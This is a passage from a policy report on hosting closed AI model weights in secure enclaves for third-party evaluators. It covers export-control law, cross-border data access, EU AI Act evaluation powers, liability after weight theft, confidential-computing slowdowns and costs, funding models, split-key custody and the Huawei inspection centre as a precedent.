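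The answer then depends on whether the weights are controlled. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that this announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the weights control was therefore still legally in effect.

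Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed that control, 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that the government never enforced the 2025 rule. As of early December 2026, the control list has no category specifically for model weights. Developers still cannot send technology to sanctioned buyers or for prohibited uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction.

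The government can also restrict a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which says that it needs a licence for particular exports. The June order against Anthropic was one of these. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters are usually private, and the one to Anthropic was broader than any before it.

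Commerce gave two legal grounds for the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which Commerce used to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, partly arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), but that did not settle whether it had been entitled to impose them.

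The letter matters to enclaves because it treated remote use of a model as an export. BIS had for years taken a different view, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could let foreigners use software on a US server without exporting it, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. An enclave fits this description well if the output reviewer does the job properly, but less well if the visiting team reads the model's source code or leaves with details of its architecture.

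The November rule narrows the older position but does not abolish it. Its new limits on remote access cover large amounts of computing power for companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The limits start at the equivalent of roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips, far more than research in an eight-chip enclave would use. A bill to let the government restrict remote access more generally was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not currently have this power.

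Choosing a different American host would not avoid another letter like the one in June, because the restriction depends on the researcher's nationality, not the building. When Commerce partly relaxed the order on 26 June, it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners", along with those partners' foreign staff. A host that expects foreign visitors could ask in advance to be included in any such exemption, but if the exemption covered only the host's employees, it might still exclude visitors who work for a university.

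Moving the weights to London or Lugano is an export in the ordinary sense, even though it needs no special weights licence today. But US rules do not count sending unclassified technology abroad as an export if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient and meets certain other conditions. Anyone who passes on the key knowing that this will release the contents still needs whatever licence the contents would have required. If Congress or BIS controlled weights again, releasing the key to a foreign enclave could therefore be the step that needs a licence, and the key holder could be the exporter. It is unclear how this would apply to a TEE, because the decrypted weights go to a machine and a person might never see them.

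A foreign host also has to get chips. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US that meet reporting requirements. If Singapore's AI safety institute built its own enclave, its supplier would need a licence, while an American cloud company that met the reporting requirements could equip a site there without one.

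### A European building with an American owner

In 2013, US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant could not reach them there. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. An American warrant could therefore reach an enclave in Frankfurt on machines owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

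The CLOUD Act makes little difference to an American developer's weights, because investigators who wanted them could go to the developer, which has its own copy in the United States. The Act matters more for what Europeans bring to the enclave, such as secret test questions and unpublished findings. It would also matter to a European developer such as France's Mistral, whose weights might otherwise never be under an American company's control.

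US officials need a warrant or another legal order to obtain data under the Act, and a provider can ask a court to take foreign law into account. The Act does not require companies to be able to decrypt their customers' data, so a cloud provider that never held the key could hand over only encrypted files. The Act applies to companies that offer communications, storage or computing to the public. A small enclave for a dozen vetted teams might fall outside that definition, but the commercial cloud provider hosting it would still be covered.

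The EU's Data Act, by contrast, requires cloud providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or national law. An American cloud provider could therefore receive a US order that EU law requires it to resist. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had not happened so far.

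A European nonprofit with its own machines, or a university centre such as CSCS in Switzerland, would be harder for US investigators to reach directly. The investigators would usually have to ask the host's government for help, as British police did in the Boston College case, and a local judge could then refuse. A European institute that rented machines from an American cloud provider would lose much of this advantage unless it kept the encryption keys from the provider.

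### Can the EU demand the weights?

European officials now have the clearest legal power to require access to a closed model's weights. A bill before Congress would let the US energy secretary ask for them, while the British institute still relies on voluntary access.

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or when that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission can carry out the evaluation through its AI Office or appoint independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this power starts to apply. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is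 higher.

The detailed rules, which came into force on 10 August, are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They allow the Commission to ask for:

- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- any level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

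Neither Article 92 nor these rules specify where the access must take place. Each request has to state the technical means, conditions and deadline, so the Commission could name a site in a particular case. It could also accept access without delivery of a copy, through a visit to the developer's offices or a session in an enclave. But the developer may not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and a badly equipped enclave could do that.

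The Commission can require a developer to turn off logs that would track what the evaluators do, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. At the developer's own site, this would weaken the defences against theft, because those logs might be the only sign of a stolen login. A separate, neutral host might therefore appeal to both sides, because it could keep the logs and check them for theft without showing the developer which tests the evaluators ran.

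Article 78 requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, secure it properly and delete it when they no longer need it. The security and deletion rules also apply to the independent experts, and the Commission must check experts' security arrangements before appointing them. If the Commission took a copy of a model's weights, the law would require it to delete the copy once it was no longer needed, whereas a developer dealing with CAISI would have to negotiate a deletion requirement.

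Article 92 does little for researchers who choose their own questions, because only the Commission and the people it appoints can use it. The Commission will recruit experts through public calls or from the Act's scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and others that have recent agreements with AI companies are not automatically ruled out, but they may have to explain why those agreements do not compromise their independence.

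Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access for voluntary evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code does not explain what this means in practice. Appropriate access can follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes", which Charnock and colleagues match to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A developer could therefore follow the Code in many cases without opening an enclave. The phrase "sufficient technical access" comes not from the Code but from the AEF-1 standard, which Transluce is using at OpenAI.

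American and European law could also conflict. If Commerce sent a second letter like the one in June while the Commission was demanding access to the same model, the developer would need a US licence to do what EU law required. Holding the evaluation in California would not solve the problem, because most of the Commission's experts would be foreign persons there too.

### Can visitors be held to the rules like employees?

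All five hosts depend on visitors keeping secrets. Developers already use non-disclosure agreements with their staff and could use similar ones with auditors. But Casper and colleagues doubt that, without outside legal structures, a developer could give visitors the same incentive that employees have to follow its rules. An employee who breaks the rules can lose their salary, shares and career at the company, while a visiting academic has a different employer and may have little money to pay damages.

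Financial auditing shows what such structures could look like. Auditors of US public companies must register with an oversight board and follow its standards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts their conflicts of interest, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish them for trading on what they learn. An auditor who leaks a client's secrets therefore risks losing the right to practise, which deters leaks more than a lawsuit over one contract would. AI evaluators don't face this risk because they have no equivalent licence.

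Casper and colleagues think this kind of enforcement could lower the risk from auditors to about that from employees. They also point out that employees may be more likely to spread know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. A visiting academic who never joins a competitor has fewer chances to pass on what they learned.

Until a licensing system exists, the custodian could create a modest version of one. Each visitor's employer could promise to discipline staff who break the rules, and all the hosts could agree to exclude anyone who deliberately leaked a secret. An independent panel should decide such cases, because otherwise a developer could use an accusation of leaking to get rid of a critic.

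No agreement should stop evaluators from reporting crimes, and US law already limits how far an agreement can do so. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protection would not cover an evaluator who told a newspaper about a dangerous but legal model.

### One stolen login, five hosts

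Suppose a thief tricks a visiting university researcher into giving away a login, uses it for ten days and steals the weights. The developer loses $2 billion, and the university has $10 million of insurance that covers the incident. These figures are invented. Hurel and colleagues include contractual measures among the defences, but after a theft, a contract helps the developer only if someone has broken it and can pay.

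The developer has a strong claim against the thief, who may be unknown or abroad. Its claim against the university depends on what the researcher did. Sharing a password or turning off a security key would probably break the agreement, but a researcher who followed every rule and was still deceived may not have broken it. Even if the developer won and collected all the insurance, it would recover 0.5% of its loss.

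**At the developer's own site**, there is no separate host to sue. The university would also argue that the developer issued the login, ran the monitoring and missed ten days of unusual activity.

**At a US government institute**, the developer would face sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue the government only where it has agreed to it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for negligence by federal employees, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement, such as how to divide a security budget. A claim would be stronger if staff had ignored a binding rule. In 2005, a federal appeals court let a drug company's claim go ahead after the Food and Drug Administration posted the company's manufacturing secrets on its website, because officials had no discretion to disclose them. A developer should therefore make sure the institute adopts important safeguards, such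 as hardware security keys, as binding written rules.

The developer could also sue in the Court of Federal Claims over a broken agreement, if the agreement allowed for damages. It is unlikely to get a promise of unlimited compensation, because federal agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not approved. AISI would be easier to sue, since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people bring most contract and negligence claims against the British government.

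**At a national laboratory**, the Tort Claims Act does not cover negligence by a contractor. The developer would sue the company that runs the site, which might have few assets. The Department of Energy reimburses its laboratory contractors for many legal liabilities, so taxpayers might eventually pay. But if the theft happened on a classified network, the government could keep crucial evidence out of court as a state secret, which might end the case.

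**At a nonprofit** with $20 million in insurance and assets, the developer could recover at most 1% of its loss.

**At a commercial cloud**, the host could afford to pay much more but has probably limited its liability by contract. Standard cloud terms often cap damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a customer that had only rented eight chips for six weeks, at $4 an hour each, could recover at most about $32,000. If the evaluators rented the machines, the developer might have no contract with the cloud. The developer should therefore sign the agreement too and negotiate a separate, higher cap for a leak of the weights. The cloud could also argue that it did nothing wrong because its systems had accepted a valid login.

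Insurance would cover little of the loss from a leak. A cyber policy may pay for investigators, lawyers and claims by other people, but many policies exclude the lost value of the policyholder's own trade secrets. Insurers may also dispute a claim for theft by a foreign state under an exclusion for war or state-backed attacks. They would also struggle to price coverage for the weights without reliable figures on thefts or on what a leaked frontier model costs its owner.

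A leak could also harm the public. If criminals used the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer, the host and the university. It would have to show that their carelessness caused the harm, even though the thieves and the hospital's attackers had both acted in between. The enclave contract should specify who defends such claims and who pays, because legal fees alone could bankrupt a small host.

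A developer could not rely on any host in this example to repay a large share of the loss. It would do better to bargain for hardware security keys, a strict limit on outgoing data and a duty to report suspicious logins within hours. It could also ask for damages that the host could pay but would want to avoid.

The table assumes hosts in the US unless it names another country.

| Legal question | Developer's site | Safety institute | National laboratory | Nonprofit | Commercial cloud |
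|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trade secret still safe? | Yes, if visitors sign | Yes; criminal law binds federal staff | Yes, but contractor staff need a contractual duty | Yes, if everyone signs and security is well documented | Yes; hosting closed models is common practice |
| Who could demand records? | Parties to lawsuits | The public under FOIA, with strong exemptions for weights | The public under FOIA, with further limits for classified work | Parties to lawsuits; sometimes the public, under state law | Parties to lawsuits and investigators |
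| Could export law keep foreigners out? | Yes, by a letter to the developer | Yes, as at the developer's site | Yes, and classified work excludes most of them anyway | Yes; a foreign site also involves an actual export | Yes; a foreign site also involves an actual export |
| What if the site is in Europe? | US courts can still reach a US developer | AISI answers to British law, but a US-owned cloud beneath it answers to US law too | CSCS answers to Swiss law | Local law applies if the host owns its machines | The CLOUD Act still reaches a US-owned cloud |
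| Could it satisfy an EU demand for access? | Yes, but turning off logs weakens security | Only if the Commission accepts the site | Unlikely on a classified network | Yes, if the Commission accepts the site | Yes, if the Commission accepts the site |
| Who pays after a leak? | The developer bears almost all of it | Perhaps the government, if staff broke a binding rule | The contractor, perhaps with public money | The nonprofit, until it goes bankrupt | The cloud, up to the cap in its contract |

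## What does each arrangement cost, and who pays?

Every host has to provide and guard computers, pay staff to run them, and check visitors' backgrounds. The developer also has to get its model working on the host's machines. Some of these costs rise with the amount of research, and others are fixed.

Computing costs depend on the use of GPUs, the chips that run large models. One GPU working for one hour is a GPU-hour. The cost of a year's research is

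yearly cost = *G* × *p* × (1 + *s*) + *F*

*G* is the number of GPU-hours the research would take on an unprotected machine, and *p* is the price of one GPU-hour. The slowdown *s* is the extra time the work takes inside a TEE, so 0.1 means 10% longer. In a guarded room without a TEE, *s* is zero. *F* is the cost of the premises, staff, vetting and engineering. The cost per project is the total divided by the number of projects.

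### A year of research on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain measured *s* in a demonstration on Tinfoil's machines. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that GLM-5.1, with interpretability tools attached, took 33.4% longer inside the TEE. Eight H200 GPUs running all year provide 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 GPU-hours. Work that would fill those hours outside the TEE would need about 93,500 GPU-hours inside it, so the team would have to rent a second machine for about four months or do a quarter less work.

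The market price of renting an H200 was $6.88 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the year's computing would cost about $643,000, including $161,000 for the protection. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the same chip at $5.40 an hour, which would reduce the total to $505,000. These prices are not quotes for machines with the TEE switched on, and a specialist host could charge more.

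Prices also change quickly. The market price of an H200 rose 14.7% in the last week of November. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, raised its price for a reserved machine with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour early in the year, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* later listed the same machine at $47.76, 38% above the original $34.61. A research grant written a year before the work begins could easily fall short.

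### Why reading activations slows the model down

GLM-5.1 ran only 6.7% slower in the TEE under ordinary use. The slowdown comes from the way the CPU controls the GPU.

Generating one word or word fragment takes hundreds of GPU operations. The CPU can send an instruction for each, but to save time the software normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. AISI's vllm-lens, the tool in the demonstration, copies out the activations with small pieces of code that a replay would skip, so it turns recording off and the CPU has to send every instruction separately.

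A TEE encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU but doesn't slow the GPU's calculations. It therefore adds little delay when one instruction starts the whole sequence, and much more when the CPU sends hundreds. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 12 millionths of a second of extra delay per instruction. In their simulation of a model producing text, each step used about 181 instructions. With the TEE, a step took 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent the instructions one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when a single instruction replayed a recording of them.

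McCann-Sayles and Verma separated the effects by timing the same task in several ways. The seconds below are for a different model from GLM-5.1.

| How the model ran | Without TEE | With TEE | Slowdown from TEE | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| One instruction at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | — |
| One at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

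Copying the activations adds almost no time. Turning off recording makes the task take about three and a half times as long even without a TEE, so a team studying activations in the developer's offices with the same tool would face the same slowdown. Only the slowdowns in the last two columns are attributable to an enclave.

Better software could reduce both losses. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording most of the model and running only the layers under study one instruction at a time. If that cut the TEE slowdown to 6.7%, the year's computing would cost about $514,000 instead of $643,000, and the work would also need fewer GPU-hours.

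The slowdown is different for fine-tuning. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that a TEE cut the training speed of Gemma 4 31B by 18.0% when they trained all its weights, and by 32.3% with LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small set of added weights. Losing 32.3% of the speed means the work takes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.323) = 1.48 times as long, so *s* is 0.48, not 0.32. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of only 10% to 13% for training on eight newer B200 chips, but they used different models and software. It is therefore worth testing the actual project for a day before fixing the budget figure.

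Costs also depend on how researchers work. With software that had not been adapted to TEEs, Verma and Drean found delays of more than 100% when a machine handled only a few requests at a time. Sending one prompt, reading the activations and then sending another would therefore be the most expensive way to work. Sending prompts in large batches spreads the delay over more work.

### Models that need more than eight GPUs

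A closed frontier model may be much larger than GLM-5.1. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, too little for weights that take up several terabytes. AWS rents a rack of 72 for $761.90 an hour. A year at that rate would cost $6.7 million, and a 33.4% slowdown would raise the cost of the same work to $8.9 million, or 89% of CAISI's annual budget. The GLM-5.1 example would use about 6%.

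The 33.4% figure is also a guess at this scale, because Pour Demain used a single machine with eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure work spread over several machines, but they explain that it is harder to do efficiently in a TEE. Trask and colleagues list protected clusters as a next step for their method.

Finding the chips may be as hard as paying for them. Amazon has largely sold its big blocks of committed computing capacity through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). AWS still takes short reservations, but ITPro reports that customers can book them no more than eight weeks ahead and for up to several weeks. These reservations suit a single visit better than a permanent enclave. AWS also charges for them upfront, which can be awkward for a university that receives its grant in instalments.

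### People, premises and porting

For a small model, the time people spend approving changes can cost more than the idle machine. At the pace of the GPT-2 pilot, approving ten changes to an analysis would take about four and a half hours. Leaving eight H200s idle for that time would cost about $250. If four people took part in each approval, at a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, their time would cost $2,700. Leaving the rack of 72 GPUs idle would cost about $3,400, which is more than the people's time.

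Part of the cost of vetting comes from delay. A background check may cost less than a researcher's salary for the months spent waiting, and a team that cannot start may lose its reserved machines. Hosts could save money by accepting one another's checks, and returning visitors would need only an update.

The cost of porting, or adapting the model's software to the host's machines, is the hardest to predict. The software may rely on the developer's own chips or on features that the TEE disables. NVIDIA's protection turns off the usual tools for timing and profiling GPU operations because they could leak information, which makes it harder for engineers to find out why a model runs slowly. Rewriting the software was too big a job for the Gemini trial, and a developer that did it might have to repeat part of the work for each new model.

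Someone also has to build the tools that let evaluators read activations without copying the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a small pilot facility to develop and test them. It makes sense to fund this work with public money, because every host could use the tools and no single developer has much reason to pay for them. AISI's free vllm-lens is already an example of a publicly funded tool.

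### What existing budgets cover

Published budgets give a sense of scale, though none of them is the price of a secure enclave for outsiders.

| Body | Money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | The whole centre and all its work |
| AISI | About $80 million a year, judging by ABC News' comparison with CAISI | The whole institute, including its research |
| Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol | £225 million | Creating a machine with 5,448 GPUs |
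| NDIF | $9 million grant | A research service for models that anyone can download |
| AVERI | $13 million sought for two years | An organisation of 14 staff, with no secure site |

AVERI's target comes to about $464,000 per employee per year. That includes expenses other than salaries, so a budget for salaries alone would probably be too small.

Large sites have an advantage because they can buy chips on terms a small nonprofit could not get. Isambard-AI, for example, cost £225 million, or about £41,000 per GPU. If it ran without a break for five years, each GPU-hour would cost less than £1 before electricity, staff and repairs. Any idle time would raise the cost of each hour used.

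Supercomputers usually hold users' jobs in a queue and run each one when there is room. *Beyond Pre-Training* explains that a model kept running for people to query at any time fits this system poorly and can leave expensive computers idle when few people are using it. If a machine is busy only half the time, each useful hour costs twice as much. A national laboratory could keep the price down by asking evaluators to prepare large batches of prompts for the queue, but the evaluators could then not react quickly to what they find.

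### How the number of projects changes the ranking

A project that needs eight H200s for six weeks without a TEE would spend about $55,000 on computing at the late-November price. In a TEE, with a 33.4% slowdown, the computing would take eight weeks and cost $74,000. The table adds invented figures for the other costs.

- The developer spends $100,000 a year on a programme for visitors, plus $150,000 of staff time on each project.
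- In a commercial cloud, porting the model costs $500,000 a year, and reviewing the code and results costs $75,000 per project.
- A shared guarded site without a TEE has the same porting cost. It also spends $2 million on guards and $500,000 on the building and technicians. Vetting and other support cost $25,000 per project.

| Host | Average cost with 1 project a year | With 10 projects | With 50 projects |
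|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's site | $305,000 | $215,000 | $207,000 |
| Commercial cloud | $649,000 | $199,000 | $159,000 |
| Shared guarded site | $3.08 million | $380,000 | $140,000 |

The developer's site is cheapest for one project because it already has the guards, the machines and a working copy of the model. The cloud becomes cheaper from the eighth project, and the shared site is cheapest from the 37th. Fifty projects would keep about six machines busy all year, which would require enough qualified teams to use them. If the projects were divided among five developers, each with its own porting and visitor programme, all three average costs would rise but their order would stay the same.

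The developer's cost advantage is even greater if its GPUs would otherwise sit idle, since it then pays for little more than electricity. But when computing is scarce, lending GPUs to evaluators means giving up the chance to use them for training or for paying customers. A developer may therefore lend them readily when it has spare capacity but be reluctant just before a launch, when outside research is most useful.

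A national laboratory could have a much lower fixed cost than the shared site in the table because it already employs guards for other work. A safety institute without a suitable building would face costs closer to the shared site's.

### How the payer can influence the findings

Whoever pays for a study can weaken it by limiting its budget, even if they never censor the results. Suppose a model misbehaves on average once in every 1,000 prompts. A team that can afford 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the budget allows only 300 prompts, the chance falls to 26%. The team would then usually find no problem and could accurately report that, but the result would be much weaker evidence that the model behaves well.

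In Trask and colleagues' design, the party that launches and pays for the TEE can also switch it off. A developer that pays by the day could end a study by refusing the next bill. Paying in full in advance removes that option, so Amazon's upfront billing, though inconvenient, helps here as long as the evaluators hold the reservation in their own account.

**A developer fee** is the quickest way to start. It needs no new law, and the company that profits from the model pays for the research. But a fee for each project gives the developer a reason to approve fewer and shorter projects, and evaluators who depend on these fees have a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. It is better for the developer to pay for computing but not for the evaluators' work, as OpenAI does with Transluce, though OpenAI still decides how much computing to provide. A developer could reduce the conflict further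 by committing a fixed sum for several years and letting someone else divide it among teams.

**Public money** makes evaluators depend on the government instead of the companies. Ministers can cut a budget after an embarrassing report, or favour research that suits their policies. Public funders also tend to favour their own country's researchers, as with NDIF's rule on US affiliation. Giving grants to research teams and letting them choose the host would be safer than giving all the money to one institute, because a host that treated critics badly would lose their business.

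**An industry levy** makes every large developer contribute, whether or not it likes the research. In US financial regulation, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly funds the board that oversees auditors mainly through a fee on public companies, divided among them by market value. A developer pays the same levy whether evaluators run one test or a hundred, so it saves nothing by turning them away.

The shared site in the table would cost $7 million a year for 50 projects. Seven developers paying equal shares would each owe $1 million, or about 14% of the total, just under the 15% limit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In practice, a levy based on revenue would fall mostly on the two or three largest companies. They could lobby to reduce it, so the law should fix the rate for several years and give payers no say in how the money is spent.

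A levy is the best of the three ways to pay for a shared site's guards, staff and machines, because those costs recur every year and a host that fears losing its income is easy to influence. Each developer should pay to port its own model, since only its engineers can make the work cheaper. To keep developers from using that expense as a reason to refuse access, the levy's administrators could set a standard allowance and ask an independent engineer to check any larger claim. Until legislators pass a levy, the nearest substitute would be a multi-year fund financed by several developers and by public or charitable donors, but any developer could still decline to renew its share.

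## Can the site, the keys and the oversight belong to different parties?

Different parties can fill the six roles in an enclave. A developer that would never give a government agency a readable copy of its model might let the agency guard an encrypted one. Evaluators who worry about a developer controlling the logs might still work in its building if another party kept the logs. Dividing the roles means nobody has to trust one party with everything, but it also gives more parties the power to stop the work.

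### Three ways to divide an enclave

| Design | Host | Operator | Key holder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room in the developer's building | Developer | Independent company or nonprofit | Developer | The developer can close the room |
| Public building | Safety institute or national laboratory | The host's own staff | Developer | The state could attack the hardware during a session |
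| Commercial cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company, or a nonprofit renting from it | Developer, evaluator and a third party, jointly | The key holders may disagree |

**In the developer's building**, the developer would not have to move the weights. The operator would manage the accounts, the logs and the evaluators' storage, so the developer's engineers could no longer erase the evaluators' work by mistake. In a guarded room, however, the operator's staff could read the weights, so the developer would want to vet those staff as strictly as its own employees.

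**In a public building**, the state would supply the guards and machines, and the developer's system would release the key to a TEE for one session at a time. If a new minister changed the agency's mandate, the developer could stop releasing the key, leaving the agency with files it could not read. But evaluators would need the developer's consent for every session, so moving to a public building would not make their access any more certain.

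**In a commercial cloud**, the developer, the evaluator and a third party, such as a nonprofit that does no evaluations, would each hold part of the key, and the cloud provider would hold none of it. How well this works depends on how many of the three have to agree.

### How three parties can share one key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a secret key among several holders. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each of three holders one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can recover the key by drawing the line through their points and finding where it crosses the axis. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and slightly different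 arithmetic. To require all three holders, they use a curve that takes three points to determine instead of a line.

The three holders should each check the TEE's attestation and combine their parts only inside the TEE. If they combined the parts on an ordinary computer, a thief could attack that computer instead of the holders.

The table uses invented numbers. Each holder has a 5% chance a year of losing its part to a thief and a 10% chance of refusing a given project, and the holders act independently. The last column adds a 1% yearly chance that a thief finds a flaw in the running system.

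| Who must agree | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that a project is blocked | Chance of theft, including the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 10% | 5.95% |
| All three holders | 0.0125% | 27.1% | 1.01% |
| Any two of the three | 0.725% | 2.8% | 1.72% |
| The developer and either of the others | 0.49% | 10.9% | 1.48% |

If all three must agree, a thief has to compromise every one of them, and the chance is 0.05³ = 0.000125. But a single refusal blocks the project, so the chance of a blockage is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If any two are enough, a thief needs at least two parts:

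3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

It also takes at least two refusals to block a project:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The two-of-three rule is better than a single holder on both counts, but it would let the evaluator and the third party decrypt the weights against the developer's wishes, which few developers would accept. Requiring the developer and either of the others removes that objection, but nearly all the blockages then come from the developer. Under this rule, the stored copy in the enclave also adds very little security risk, because a thief who can get the developer's part may already be able to steal the original weights from the developer.

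Shared keys protect only the stored weights. During a session, the TEE holds the decrypted weights, and a thief who exploits a flaw in the chip or the approved software can take them without a key. Leaving out the risk of such a flaw, theft is 58 times as likely when two of the three parties must agree as when all three must, but including it reduces the ratio to 1.7. Once two parties have to agree, a developer would gain more from a stricter limit on outgoing data than from requiring the third to agree as well.

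The holders may not be independent either. If all three kept their parts in the same cloud company's key service, one flaw there could expose the whole key. A lawsuit or government order could also make them all refuse at once. If they always refused together, the chance of a blockage would be 10% under either rule, so the two-of-three rule would lose its advantage.

### Rules that travel with the weights

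OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 for deciding when a system may decrypt a model outside its developer's servers. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware allowed to open them. Both the developer and the custodian sign it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique. The custodian runs a key broker, a service that releases the decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation matches the list.

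Neither side can quietly change the rules after signing, because the broker accepts only the manifest that the two agreed on. In Siddique's example, the broker released a key to the approved software and refused it to a modified version. A research enclave would also need the evaluator to sign the manifest, so that nobody can replace the test software without the evaluator's consent. In a public building, the developer or a third party should run the broker, because a government custodian would otherwise hold both the files and the key.

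The standard also requires the software using the weights to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the software fails to do so, it must stop and wipe the key from memory. A developer could therefore end a session in someone else's building by refusing renewal, without sending anyone there. It could also end an embarrassing study halfway through, so the contract should make renewal automatic unless a listed problem arises, such as a newly discovered flaw in the chip.

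The standard is still a preview. Its 91 public tests pass, but they use synthetic evidence instead of real chips and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Even on real hardware, the standard would not stop an attacker who had extracted the chip's signing key. Siddique adds that approved software can still export the weights if it has an export function, so someone has to review the software before anyone signs.

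### Huawei's inspection centre

Governments have tried divided oversight of secret technology before. In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The government wanted specialists to examine the source code of Huawei equipment used in British phone networks for weaknesses.

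Huawei owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which had 39 staff at the end of 2020, and agreed its budget. The state vetted the staff to the level it requires for its intelligence services. Vetting typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until it was finished. A board oversaw HCSEC from 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited HCSEC's independence every year. These details come from the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

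The arrangement produced harsh reports about Huawei, which paid for it. In 2019 the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, though it did not attribute them to Chinese state interference, according to Skadden (2019). The board could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, the South China Morning Post reported. The next year it disclosed a flaw of "national significance" and expressed no confidence in Huawei's plan to fix the underlying problems, according to Converge Digest. During 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, but the board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of its products.

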